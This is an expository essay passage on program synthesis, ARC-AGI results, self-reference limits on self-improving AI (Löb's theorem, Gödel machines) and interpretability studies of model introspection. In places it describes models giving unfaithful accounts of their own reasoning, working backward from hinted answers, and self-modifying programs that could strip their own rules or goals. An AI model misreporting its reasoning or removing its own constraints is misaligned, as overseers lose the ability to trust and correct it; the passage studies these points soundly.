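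FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points forming a line. Three points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. The points that use only 0 and 1 are an easy example of a cap set, since three values can't all differ when there are only two to choose from. In eight dimensions, this gives 256 of the 6,561 possible points. Mathematicians had found a cap set of 496 points, and FunSearch found one of 512.

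The researchers wrote the main program, which goes through the points in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities.

The researchers learned more from the code than they would have from a list of 512 points, which would have set the same record. By studying one program, they noticed a symmetry in its solution to a closely related problem. They then searched only for symmetric solutions and found better ones. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team, told Google DeepMind (2023) that he learned something from studying the programs. AlphaEvolve, a successor, applies the same kind of search to entire codebases.

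### Scores on ARC-AGI

FunSearch can spend a very long time on one problem whose solutions can be scored precisely. A general intelligence also has to work out unfamiliar rules from little evidence. The most widely used test of this is ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle has a few before-and-after pairs, like the two above but with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, and the solver has to produce the result for a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can program the rules in advance.

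Chollet suggested treating ARC-AGI as program synthesis, with a neural network to guide the search. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on the annual contest, brute-force search dominated the 2020 competition. By 2024 people were also using language models to write candidate programs, but with similar amounts of computation both methods scored in the 40% range.

ARC-AGI-2, the harder version from 2025, leaves out every puzzle that brute force could solve. A neural network called NVARC won the first contest on it with a score of 24.0%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a much stronger and more expensive entry by a researcher named Land, in which several language models write programs and an evaluator chooses among the results. Land's entry cost $38.90 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2. A few months later, Claude Opus 5 did better by reasoning in text, according to The Decoder's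 *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a system its authors built with no neural network. It finds programs that describe the examples compactly, using evolutionary search guided by pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement and counting. By contrast, Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports on a network of 75 million weights that produces the answer grid without writing a program.

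| System | How it answers | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | program search without a network | not given | 13.3% |
| Cognizant's small network | direct output | about 76% | about 17% |
| NVARC | neural network | not given | 24.0% |
| Land's system | programs by language models | 94.5% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | reasoning in text | 97.5% | 90.4% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles and very different budgets, so only the large gaps mean much. Land also used older models than Opus 5, so it is hard to tell whether the advantage came from using text rather than code or from using a newer model. But these puzzles can clearly be solved without readable programs. By December 2026, ARC-AGI-2 could no longer separate the best methods. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four contest teams passed 85% on it and the winner reached 91.25%.

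### World models in code

A program can also describe how a whole environment behaves. Such a program is a world model, and for a maze game it might contain a line like this:

`if action == "left" and not wall(x - 1, y): x = x - 1`

With enough of these lines, a planner can try thousands of moves inside the program before making one in the game. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind had a language model turn a game's rules and some records of play into Python, which an ordinary search algorithm then used to choose moves. In nine of ten games, this did at least as well as having the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro choose moves directly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), whose experiments cost about two dollars in total, repeated the idea with Connect Four. The code and search together beat the model that had written the code by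 29 games to 1.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* also found that a program can predict perfectly in tests and still lead to poor play. This could happen, for example, if the test positions leave out a rare situation that decides games. As with `turn, drop`, agreement with the examples is only partial evidence that a program is correct.

In those experiments the model started with the rules. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. On each level, a system that needs more moves than a good first-time human player gets

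(human moves / AI moves)²

so ten times as many moves earns 1%. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

Four months later, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described a scaffold called Schema that requires a language model to write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself and 95.35% with Schema. Nobody had independently verified the higher score, and it is somewhat inflated because the researchers used more reasoning effort to replay the games that went badly and kept the better score.

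That leaves open how much of the gain came from writing programs. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested this by giving the same models four sets of instructions on the 25 public games. In the simplest, agents kept their theory of the game as written notes. The second required a working program. The third also prompted agents to simplify the program by replacing special cases with general rules, and the fourth added tools for checking that the program reproduced every past observation exactly.

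Requiring a program didn't reliably help. With GPT-5.5, the agents that kept notes did better than those told only to keep a program, at both levels of reasoning effort. The version with exact checking scored highest in all four main settings, but sometimes only narrowly, and it used far more resources. A better model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than the choice of version. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agents with notes finished every level in 41% fewer moves than the human baseline.

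Rodionov ran each combination only once per game. Every version could also write short throwaway scripts, so the experiment did not test thinking without code. The results still suggest that strong models gain little from having to maintain a readable program, and that much of the benefit comes from checking the program against the record.

Better memory also helps a great deal. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the main change was to let the model keep its earlier reasoning, which is text. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the standard rules, a model can carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score under those rules by December 2026, at 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the same rules and 100% when it could carry its reasoning from move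 to move.

These scores may overstate how well the models handle new rules. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. Opus 5's lead over earlier models was much smaller on a private set of similar games, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

### Where is the ability?

All the program-writing systems in this comparison except AlexNot rely on an opaque network to propose the programs. People can read the programs, but they can't see how the network generated them.

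The network's opacity matters less for a finished program. Engineers check and trust human-written software even though nobody can read the programmer's brain, and the 512-point cap set is valid whatever produced it. The objection is much stronger when the system faces a new problem, because it needs the network again.

One could measure how much of a system's ability has moved into its code by switching off the network and running the code alone:

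share = (code alone − baseline) / (whole system − baseline)

The baseline is the score of a trivial method, such as playing random legal moves. If random moves score 20, the code alone 50 and the whole system 80, half of the system's ability above the baseline is in the code.

Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, came close to running this test at Google DeepMind. Illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap language model, in a chess competition. Lou and colleagues had the model write a program to check moves, try it out in the game, and revise it after each mistake. The programs eventually got every move right in tests on 145 text games. On 16 single-player games, the checker raised the model's average score from 0.673 to 0.745.

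They then had the model write a program that chose the moves itself and ran without any network:

| Player | Average score on 16 games |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.635 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 0.844 |
| Python written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.870 |

The code played much better than the model that wrote it. It also cost almost nothing to run, while testing the two GPT-5.2 players cost about $640. Its lead over the better GPT-5.2 player is less impressive than the averages suggest, since the code won three games, lost five and tied eight. The code had also been revised about 89 times on average, using feedback from the game, while the language models had no comparable practice.

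So all the ability needed during play was in readable code for these games. But Lou and colleagues produced a separate program for each game, and a program for Sudoku is useless at Blackjack. They also left two-player games out of this experiment, because a good player has to reason about an opponent, which usually requires searching through possible moves with a world model. The share of ability in readable code therefore depends on the task, and can be 100% on the game a program was written for but close to zero on another.

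A recent Minecraft experiment is near the low end even on a single task. Four agents running on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon finished the game in about 27 hours by writing JavaScript, with no human help during the run. Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) reports that they wrote 2,783 programs totaling 63,313 lines, or about 23 lines per program. Each program ran for 33.5 seconds on average, and the agents then read the result and decided what to write next. If someone had switched off the network, the agents would have stopped within about a minute. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that only 42 helper functions stayed available from one program to the next. The agents recorded some of what they learned in shared notes, which no ordinary program could have used.

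The agents wrote about 39 lines a minute for more than a day. A person could read any one of these programs, but hardly anyone could have read them all as fast as the agents wrote them.

The test must use tasks the system has never seen to show whether the ability to solve new problems has moved into code. DreamCoder suits this well because its library and its network are separate, so researchers could give the finished library to a blind search and count how many new tasks it solves. When the DreamCoder team compared versions of the system on unseen tasks, the full version did best, so at least some of the ability was in the network.

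AlexNot gives a rough idea of how far code can get on new puzzles with no network running. It scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-2, about a seventh of Claude Opus 5's score, but it takes only 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costs a few thousandths of a cent per puzzle. It also seems to solve some puzzles that networks miss, since a combination of AlexNot and NVARC reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger don't want the field to give up neural networks. Every step of AlexNot's reasoning is readable, but Claude, a neural network, helped write its code.

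## Can any system fully understand itself?

Even an AI made entirely of readable code might be unable to understand itself. People often say that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. If that were true of minds in general, nobody could build Yudkowsky's seed AI.

The saying is right about complete records. No finite machine can use just one part of itself to keep a full record of whatever state the whole machine is in. For example, a machine with 1,000 bits of memory can be in any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. If it sets aside 900 bits to record its own state, the record can take only 2⁹⁰⁰ values, so each value has to stand for 2¹⁰⁰ states on average.

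But understanding seldom requires a full record. A description can be much shorter than its subject, as when a few words describe a memory filled with a million zeros. People also find a rabbit's brain almost as baffling as their own. This suggests that brains are hard to understand mainly because they evolved without documentation and living tissue is hard to observe, and that using a brain to study a brain adds little difficulty.

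### Programs that contain themselves

A program that stored its own text in quotation marks would seem to need a second quotation inside the first, a third inside the second, and so on forever. Programmers avoid this with a simple trick. The following line of Python prints exactly itself, which makes it a "quine":

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The part in quotation marks is a template. Python replaces `%r` with the text it is given, in quotation marks, and turns `%%` into `%`. The command at the end inserts the template into itself, which rebuilds the whole line.

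The program can then do other things with its text besides printing it. This version counts its own characters and correctly prints 51:

`s = 's = %r; print(len(s %% s))'; print(len(s % s))`

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the trick is completely general. His second recursion theorem concerns any procedure f that always turns the text of one program into the text of another. For every such procedure, there is a program e that behaves exactly like its own transformed version:

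φ(e) = φ(f(e))

Here φ(e) means the function that program e computes. If f turns any text x into a program that prints x, then e is a quine. The theorem lets a programmer write any program as if it already had its own complete text.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, connect this result to the mathematician John von Neumann's work in the late 1940s on how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. He imagined a machine floating in a container of spare parts. It has a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates any tape without interpreting it, and a controller that operates both. The machine's own tape describes all three. The controller has the constructor build a new machine from the tape, has the copier duplicate the tape, and attaches the duplicate to the new machine. The tape doesn't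 have to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it. Like the tape, the template in a quine is used both as instructions and as text to copy.

Von Neumann believed there was a "critical size" below which machines could build only simpler machines. Above it, they could build more complex ones, and the process could become "explosive". He never defined this kind of complexity exactly, but he was sure it was related to self-reproduction.

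A system can contain a full description of itself and still be far from understanding it. A quine contains its entire text but cannot predict what would happen if someone changed a character. EURISKO could read and edit all of its own rules but understood very little of them.

### Predicting one's own answer

A program with access to its own text might try to work out in advance what it is going to do. Suppose someone claims to have written `predict`, which takes the text of any program that answers yes or no and returns the answer that the program will give. By Kleene's theorem, one can write a program that applies `predict` to its own text and does the opposite:

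```
def contrary():
    if predict(my_text) == "yes":
        return "no"
    return "yes"
```

The program outputs "no" if `predict` returns "yes", and "yes" if it returns "no", so the prediction is always wrong. Having `predict` run the program first does not help, because the program would call `predict`, which would run the program again, and neither would ever finish. Legg used the same kind of program against his sequence predictors.

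This rules out a predictor that works for every program, but plenty of programs can predict themselves. For example, a program that always answers "yes" could include a correct prediction of its answer. The difficulty arises when a system reacts to its predictions, as an AI trying to improve often will. If it predicts that it will make a mistake and then avoids the mistake, the prediction is false.

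Full self-simulation is also too slow. Suppose it takes ten steps to simulate one step of a program. After a million steps, a program that does nothing but simulate itself has simulated only its first 100,000. It can never learn what it will do next this way, because the simulation is always behind the program.

A related limit is that an AI may be unable to tell whether a proposed change to itself would be an improvement. Suppose an AI that scores 50 on some task considers a new version that would score 60, but only after finding an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. The new version is better if such a number exists, but otherwise it will search forever and score nothing. Mathematicians have been unable to determine whether one exists, a question known as Goldbach's problem, for more than 250 years.

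Any other computation could replace this search. A procedure that could judge every possible change could therefore also tell whether any program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Rice's theorem extends his result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to self-improvement. Any method that always gives an answer on whether a new version performs well enough must sometimes be wrong.

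A time limit largely removes the problem. An AI that cares only about the first hour of performance can run the new version for an hour and see how it performs. It can also choose only among changes it can judge, so it doesn't need to judge every conceivable change. Rice's theorem doesn't show how many useful changes this would exclude.

### The Gödel machine

An AI could avoid harmful changes by making only those that it can prove are worthwhile. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives an exact design for such an AI. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a mathematical statement can refer to itself. The machine works as follows:

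1. It starts with a solver, which does useful work and may be mediocre, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside it. The searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's entire initial program, what is known about its surroundings, and the goal, expressed as a number called utility.
2. The searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs. Each of these can also propose a rewrite of the machine's software.
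3. The searcher looks for a proof of one kind of theorem about the current proposal:
 `utility(rewrite now) > utility(keep searching)`
4. If it finds one in time, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the searcher and the axioms.
5. The new software continues from there.

In step 3, the value of continuing to search includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. A proof therefore shows that rewriting now is better than waiting, so the machine will not accept a small improvement that prevents a larger one later. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. But the guarantee depends on the axioms, and if they describe the world incorrectly, a valid proof can justify a harmful change.

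The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. If a rewrite takes an hour, doubles the speed of an important subroutine and leaves the machine years in which to benefit, it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. In an environment where pressing a lever repeatedly brings the most reward, the machine might prove that it should delete its own searcher. It could even replace its goal if doing so served the old goal better.

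Schmidhuber isn't worried about undecidability. The machine ignores improvements it can't prove, and he argues that people couldn't do much with those either. This seems to dismiss the problem too quickly. Engineers who train neural networks rarely prove that a change will help. They try it and measure the result, and they have made a great deal of progress this way.

Nobody has built a useful Gödel machine, mainly because finding proofs takes too much computation. The searcher divides its time among proof-generating programs, and longer programs get exponentially smaller shares. In a language with ten instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets 1/10²⁰ of the time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the search will take about 10²³ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps a second. The machine could later rewrite its searcher to be faster,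 but it has to find the first proof with the slow one. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) calls this approach theoretically optimal but computationally infeasible.

A better proof searcher would help, but the machine also needs suitable axioms. Nobody knows what axioms would let it prove that editing some of a language model's weights will improve the answers the model gives the public.

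In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, discussed his work on a real Gödel machine. He had built a programming system called Sleight, in which running code can inspect and change itself about 50 million times a second on an ordinary desktop computer. He considered the problem of self-inspection and self-modification solved. He was less sure how well existing theorem provers would work, because they are usually designed to reason about things that don't change, while a Gödel machine has to reason about a running program that contains the prover. He also doubted that anyone could simply start such a machine and wait. He expected AI systems to need long supervision, testing and correction, much as children do.

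Later projects borrowed the name but gave up the proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, tests its changes on benchmarks.

### Löb's theorem

An AI that acts only on proof has another problem if its successor will also act only on proof. Take a system of axioms and rules, T, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □X for "T proves X". Anyone who relies on T assumes that whatever it proves is true, or □X → X. The German logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 how little of this T can prove about itself. In the form that *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives,

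if T proves (□X → X), then T proves X.

T can therefore vouch for its own proofs of a statement only if it can already prove the statement.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, as a quine does. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then X", or □L → X. Now suppose that T proves □X → X, and reason inside T:

1. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L. L and □L together give X, so T proves X. Hence □L → □X.
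2. By assumption, □X → X. Hence □L → X.
3. But □L → X is just what L means, so T has now proved L.
4. Since T has proved L, it can also prove □L, and step 2 then gives X.

If X is the statement 0 = 1, the theorem means that T can prove that it never proves 0 = 1 only if it does prove 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

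Now imagine an AI that takes an action a only if T proves safe(a). It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The AI knows that the successor will act only when □safe(a) holds. To approve the successor, it has to conclude that these actions really will be safe, so for every possible action it must prove

□safe(a) → safe(a)

By Löb's theorem, T would then prove safe(a) for every action a, including cutting off a hospital's electricity, so T would be useless for judging safety. If T doesn't prove every action safe, the AI can't approve the successor or fully trust its own future reasoning, which also relies on T.

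LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in 2013. It also arises outside systems of arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences.

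An AI can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. If the AI's system is T plus an axiom that T is reliable, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. With ten layers of such axioms, it can have ten generations of successors, each with one layer fewer than the one before, but the tenth has no layers left and so cannot approve a successor of its own.

Researchers have found ways to avoid this loss, though each has a drawback. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two infinite chains of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of proving power. It also proposes that agents reason about which statements they may assert, a weaker notion than truth. A system can then affirm in general that its theorems are assertible, but someone still has to decide whether "assertibly safe"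 is good enough for a dangerous action. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* presents two new logics that avoid the inconsistency.

Another way out is to stop requiring certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next, but the paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility. However, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) had warned in MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, that many of the same difficulties reappear in early probabilistic logics, so using probabilities isn't enough by itself.

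Small doubts can also add up. If an AI is 99.9% sure of each successor and the risks are independent, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 generations without a failure. But computer hardware makes errors too, so a real machine could never have had complete certainty anyway. Löb's theorem limits how sure an AI can be about its successors by proof alone, but it doesn't prevent the AI from building better ones.

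### Trusting a smarter successor

An AI that had overcome the Löbian obstacle still couldn't check a smarter successor by working out what the successor would do in every situation. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds superior to their own. "Vingean reflection" is reasoning about a smarter agent in general terms, without working out each of its choices.

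The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't have predicted its moves against the world champion, or they could have beaten him themselves. They could still expect it to play well, because they knew it searched for strong positions and knew how it recognized them.

Readable programs make this kind of reasoning much easier. For example, Michaud and colleagues proved that their extracted program adds correctly for every sum, without working any of them out. But most of what an intelligent successor would do lacks the exact definition of success that addition has. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone, which engineers might verify against fixed rules of engagement, with an artificial general that must run a whole war and invent strategies nobody expected. They present Vingean reflection as an open problem and suggest starting with formal logic, because people already use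 formal proofs when they need very high reliability.

### An introspection threshold?

Von Neumann's critical size has a proposed counterpart for modern AI. Zhang and colleagues observe that self-improving AI systems tend to stall after a few rounds or to depend on outside tests. They suggest that an AI can keep improving by itself only if it can introspect, meaning that it can simulate its own operation and use the result to choose changes. This is a stricter requirement than being able to report on its internal states.

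Zhang and colleagues' model is a program that reads its own text, simulates itself for at most T steps, evaluates the simulation and writes a modified version of its text, which runs next. Kleene's theorem guarantees that such programs exist, and the researchers prove several things about them.

One theorem is that such a program can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of rewrites. In the proof, the program accepts every change and goes through all possible texts in order until it reaches the target program's text. With an alphabet of 100 characters, reaching a particular text of 100 characters could take about 10²⁰⁰ rewrites. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think the program would find an improvement.

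The theorem also matters for safety. It implies that the program could remove any rule written in its own code, so only something outside the program can enforce a rule unconditionally. However, the theorem shows only that some series of rewrites would remove the rule, not that the program would ever choose that series.

Another theorem is that a finite program that can make any chosen edit to itself, without anyone supplying its text, must contain a compact description of itself and a means of expanding it. This nearly follows from the definition, since a program that can write out an edited version of its whole text must be able to produce that text. More importantly, the proof shows only that the program needs what a quine already has, not that it must simulate itself or predict anything.

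Zhang and colleagues also show that their program becomes equivalent to a Gödel machine if it accepts only proven improvements and searches for proofs in the same way. It then has the same guarantee of optimality, but presumably also the same impractical search.

The central claim, that lasting self-improvement needs introspection, remains unproven. Zhang and colleagues call it a conjecture about their formal model, and add that meeting the requirement wouldn't guarantee better performance. The analogy with von Neumann is also weaker than it first appears. His machines pass the threshold by copying themselves. If random changes to their tapes are inherited and the more successful machines leave more copies, the machines can evolve greater complexity without predicting anything, much as evolution produced the human brain. Introspection might speed up improvement without being necessary for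 it.

They base their case about language models on architecture and other people's experiments. They point out that a model can't normally read or change all its own weights, that it does only a limited amount of computation for each word, and that its self-descriptions may repeat patterns in its training text. They call its present abilities "quasi-introspection". They note that this assessment doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem, that there is no measure of complexity on which to place a language model, and that the threshold, if there is one, might be gradual.

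They also argue that a model could represent its own weights only approximately, because weights are numerical, and that the errors would build up over generations. This seems mistaken, because a computer stores each weight as a finite string of digits and can copy it exactly any number of times. Copying the weights is therefore easier than knowing what they do.

### Knowing enough to make a change

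Engineers often improve machines without simulating them completely, and an AI could improve itself the same way. Suppose its mind were made of labelled, well-documented modules. To replace a sorting routine with a faster one, it would need to know that both return the same list in the same order, and that nothing else relies on how the old one worked. It could ignore nearly everything else about itself. Some modules might even be neural networks that nobody can read, as long as the documentation gave their purpose and the conditions under which they had proved reliable in tests.

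The AI could also work on a copy of itself. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Steunebrink warned that an agent that modifies its own running software may disable itself and be unable to recover. Modifying a copy leaves the original intact, though he added that a powerful but flawed copy might be impossible to stop.

How much the AI has to know depends on how far the effects of a change spread. Even in the small bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found, replacing the average with a count could affect many other parts of the model. A test would soon show whether the new version had stopped closing brackets. Slightly worse judgement in rare situations would be much harder to notice, and the version with that worse judgement might then evaluate the next change.

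## What do present language models know about their own workings?

To change itself, an AI needs knowledge about itself. The easiest source would be its own account of how it works. Language models readily produce such accounts, and in 2025 Anthropic's researchers were able to check one.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) uses circuit tracing to follow Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The paper describes two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. If, for example, the estimate is 92 and is never off by more than 4, the sum lies between 88 and 96, and the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

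When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9 to make 15 and carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that this explanation doesn't match the model's actual method because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic silently, with no examples to copy. It would presumably have given the same explanation whatever method it used, so the explanation is almost no evidence about the method.

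Reasoning that a model writes out before it answers can mislead in the same way. When researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. This is only weak evidence that the claim was false, because the tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. But when the researchers supplied a hint about the answer, they could see the model working backward to find steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

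A model's sense of whether it knows something is also less direct than it seems. Claude declines to answer by default, and a familiar name switches this default off. It declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't know, but when researchers switched on its features for known names, it claimed that he plays chess. Claude also makes up answers without intervention when it recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. It relies on the familiarity of the name, which is only a rough guide to the facts it has stored.

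Even an accurate self-description can be uninformative, since a model may call itself a transformer only because its training text said so. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore sets four requirements for introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This dependence must be internal, because otherwise the model could infer its state from its own earlier text, as any reader could. Finally, the model must register the state before reporting it. If researchers stimulate a model until it can hardly say anything except "love", and it then answers "love" when asked what it is thinking about, this shows that the stimulation worked but not that the model registered its state first.

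These requirements are much weaker than the self-simulation that Zhang and colleagues demand, and a system could meet them for one kind of state without meeting them for any other.

### Writing a concept into the activations

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested the second requirement by changing a model's internal state and seeing whether its report changed too. To find a pattern that stood for "bread", he recorded the model's activations just before it answered the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for many other words. This leaves a vector, a long list of numbers, that captures what is special about bread. He then added a multiple of it to one layer's activations while the model was doing something else:

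new activations = old activations + strength × bread vector

Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey repeated this with 50 randomly chosen words, and another model graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed a detection before the concept's name appeared in the text. The order matters because a model that has just written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own words that something odd was going on.

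Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer along with Opus 4, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported detecting anything. A model that answered yes at random a fifth of the time would have raised about 20 false alarms and would hardly ever have guessed the right word.

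The injection might have made the model more inclined to say yes. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it did not say yes more often. The vector might also have made the model more inclined to talk about bread, and claiming a detection let it do so. So he changed the prompt to invite the model to talk about any concept it chose if it had detected nothing. The success rate was 18% in 50 trials, about the same as before.

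In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and then added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had reached its output without the model recognizing it. At high strengths the model lost track of the task, and at very high ones it produced garbled text. When Lindsey injected the negative of a concept vector at a suitable strength, the model noticed about as often as usual, but he could see no pattern in the words it named. Detecting an injection and identifying its content therefore seem to be separate abilities.

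The model also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two answers in 50 suggested that the model had recognized the injected concept.

Lindsey himself suggests a deflationary explanation, that the model may contain something like an anomaly detector, which responds when activations don't fit the context. Naming the injected concept would then be easy, because the injected vector already makes the model more likely to mention it. He found no evidence of a general ability to inspect internal states, and thinks it more likely that several narrow circuits each support one kind of report. He can't say why a detector would have formed, since no concepts were injected during training.

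Another of his experiments is closer to a real situation, since users can sometimes write the beginning of a model's reply. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually called the word an accident. But if he injected the vector for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say the word. Injecting the vector after the reply had no such effect.

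The text was identical in every case, so the model can't have relied on the text alone. It must have checked the word against some record of what it had been about to say. This meets the requirement of dependence well, and it helps a model spot words that somebody else has inserted into its response. Yet once the model had accepted the word as its own, it also made up a reason for having thought of bread. Only its judgement that it had meant the word depended on its internal state. The best layer was slightly over halfway through the network, earlier than in the detection experiment, which is further evidence that no single faculty produces all these reports.

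### Does a model predict itself better than others can?

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested for self-knowledge by studying models' behaviour rather than their activations. They trained a model to answer hypothetical questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second letter of its answer to some prompt would be. They then trained a second model to predict the first, using the same record of the first model's behaviour. If that record were the only source of knowledge, both models should have predicted equally well. The first model did better, and Binder and colleagues concluded that it had privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that an outsider with the same data would lack. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

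Song and colleagues, whose reply Lindsey summarizes, gave another explanation. They found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. An identical twin might predict a person's choices better than a stranger, without access to that person's mind. Song and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what similarity would explain.

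Lindsey accepts part of each view. He thinks models do predict themselves best, and that they do so by drawing on their own learned concepts, which no outsider shares exactly. But he prefers to call this self-modelling, because it doesn't show that the model is aware of any of its internal processes.

A model could pass Binder's test in an even simpler way. When asked for the second letter of the answer it would give, it could start computing the answer as usual and read off the letter. This method reliably predicts one answer but doesn't explain why the model gives that answer or what would change it. Earlier tests by Laine and colleagues are consistent with this. Models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were fairly good at predicting their own outputs, but when two rules applied equally well to a situation, they did only marginally better than chance at predicting which one they would follow.

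### Training models to explain themselves

Special training might give a model a reason to describe its own workings correctly, even if ordinary training does not. Some self-knowledge appears without any training in self-description. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Wang and colleagues got the same result when they produced the risky behaviour by adding one fixed vector to the activations. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the self-description comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. A sceptic could answer that a vector for risk may make both risky choices and the word "risky" more likely, much as stimulation produces the word "love".

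Dillon Plunkett and colleagues used a test that is harder to explain this way, because the answer was a set of numbers. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices according to randomly generated preferences. In a choice between flats, for example, a preference might take this form:

value = 60 × size − 25 × noise + 10 × light

The numbers that set how much each attribute counted were random, so the models couldn't have read them anywhere. Training showed the models which option to choose but never stated the numbers. Afterwards, the models could report the numbers roughly, without looking at a list of their own choices. Practice made these reports more accurate, even for kinds of decision it hadn't covered.

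This is real and fairly precise self-knowledge of the rule that a model's choices follow. Many different networks could follow the same rule, just as infinitely many sets of weights compute the exclusive-or function. So a model's report of 60 for size does not show which of its components compare sizes, or how.

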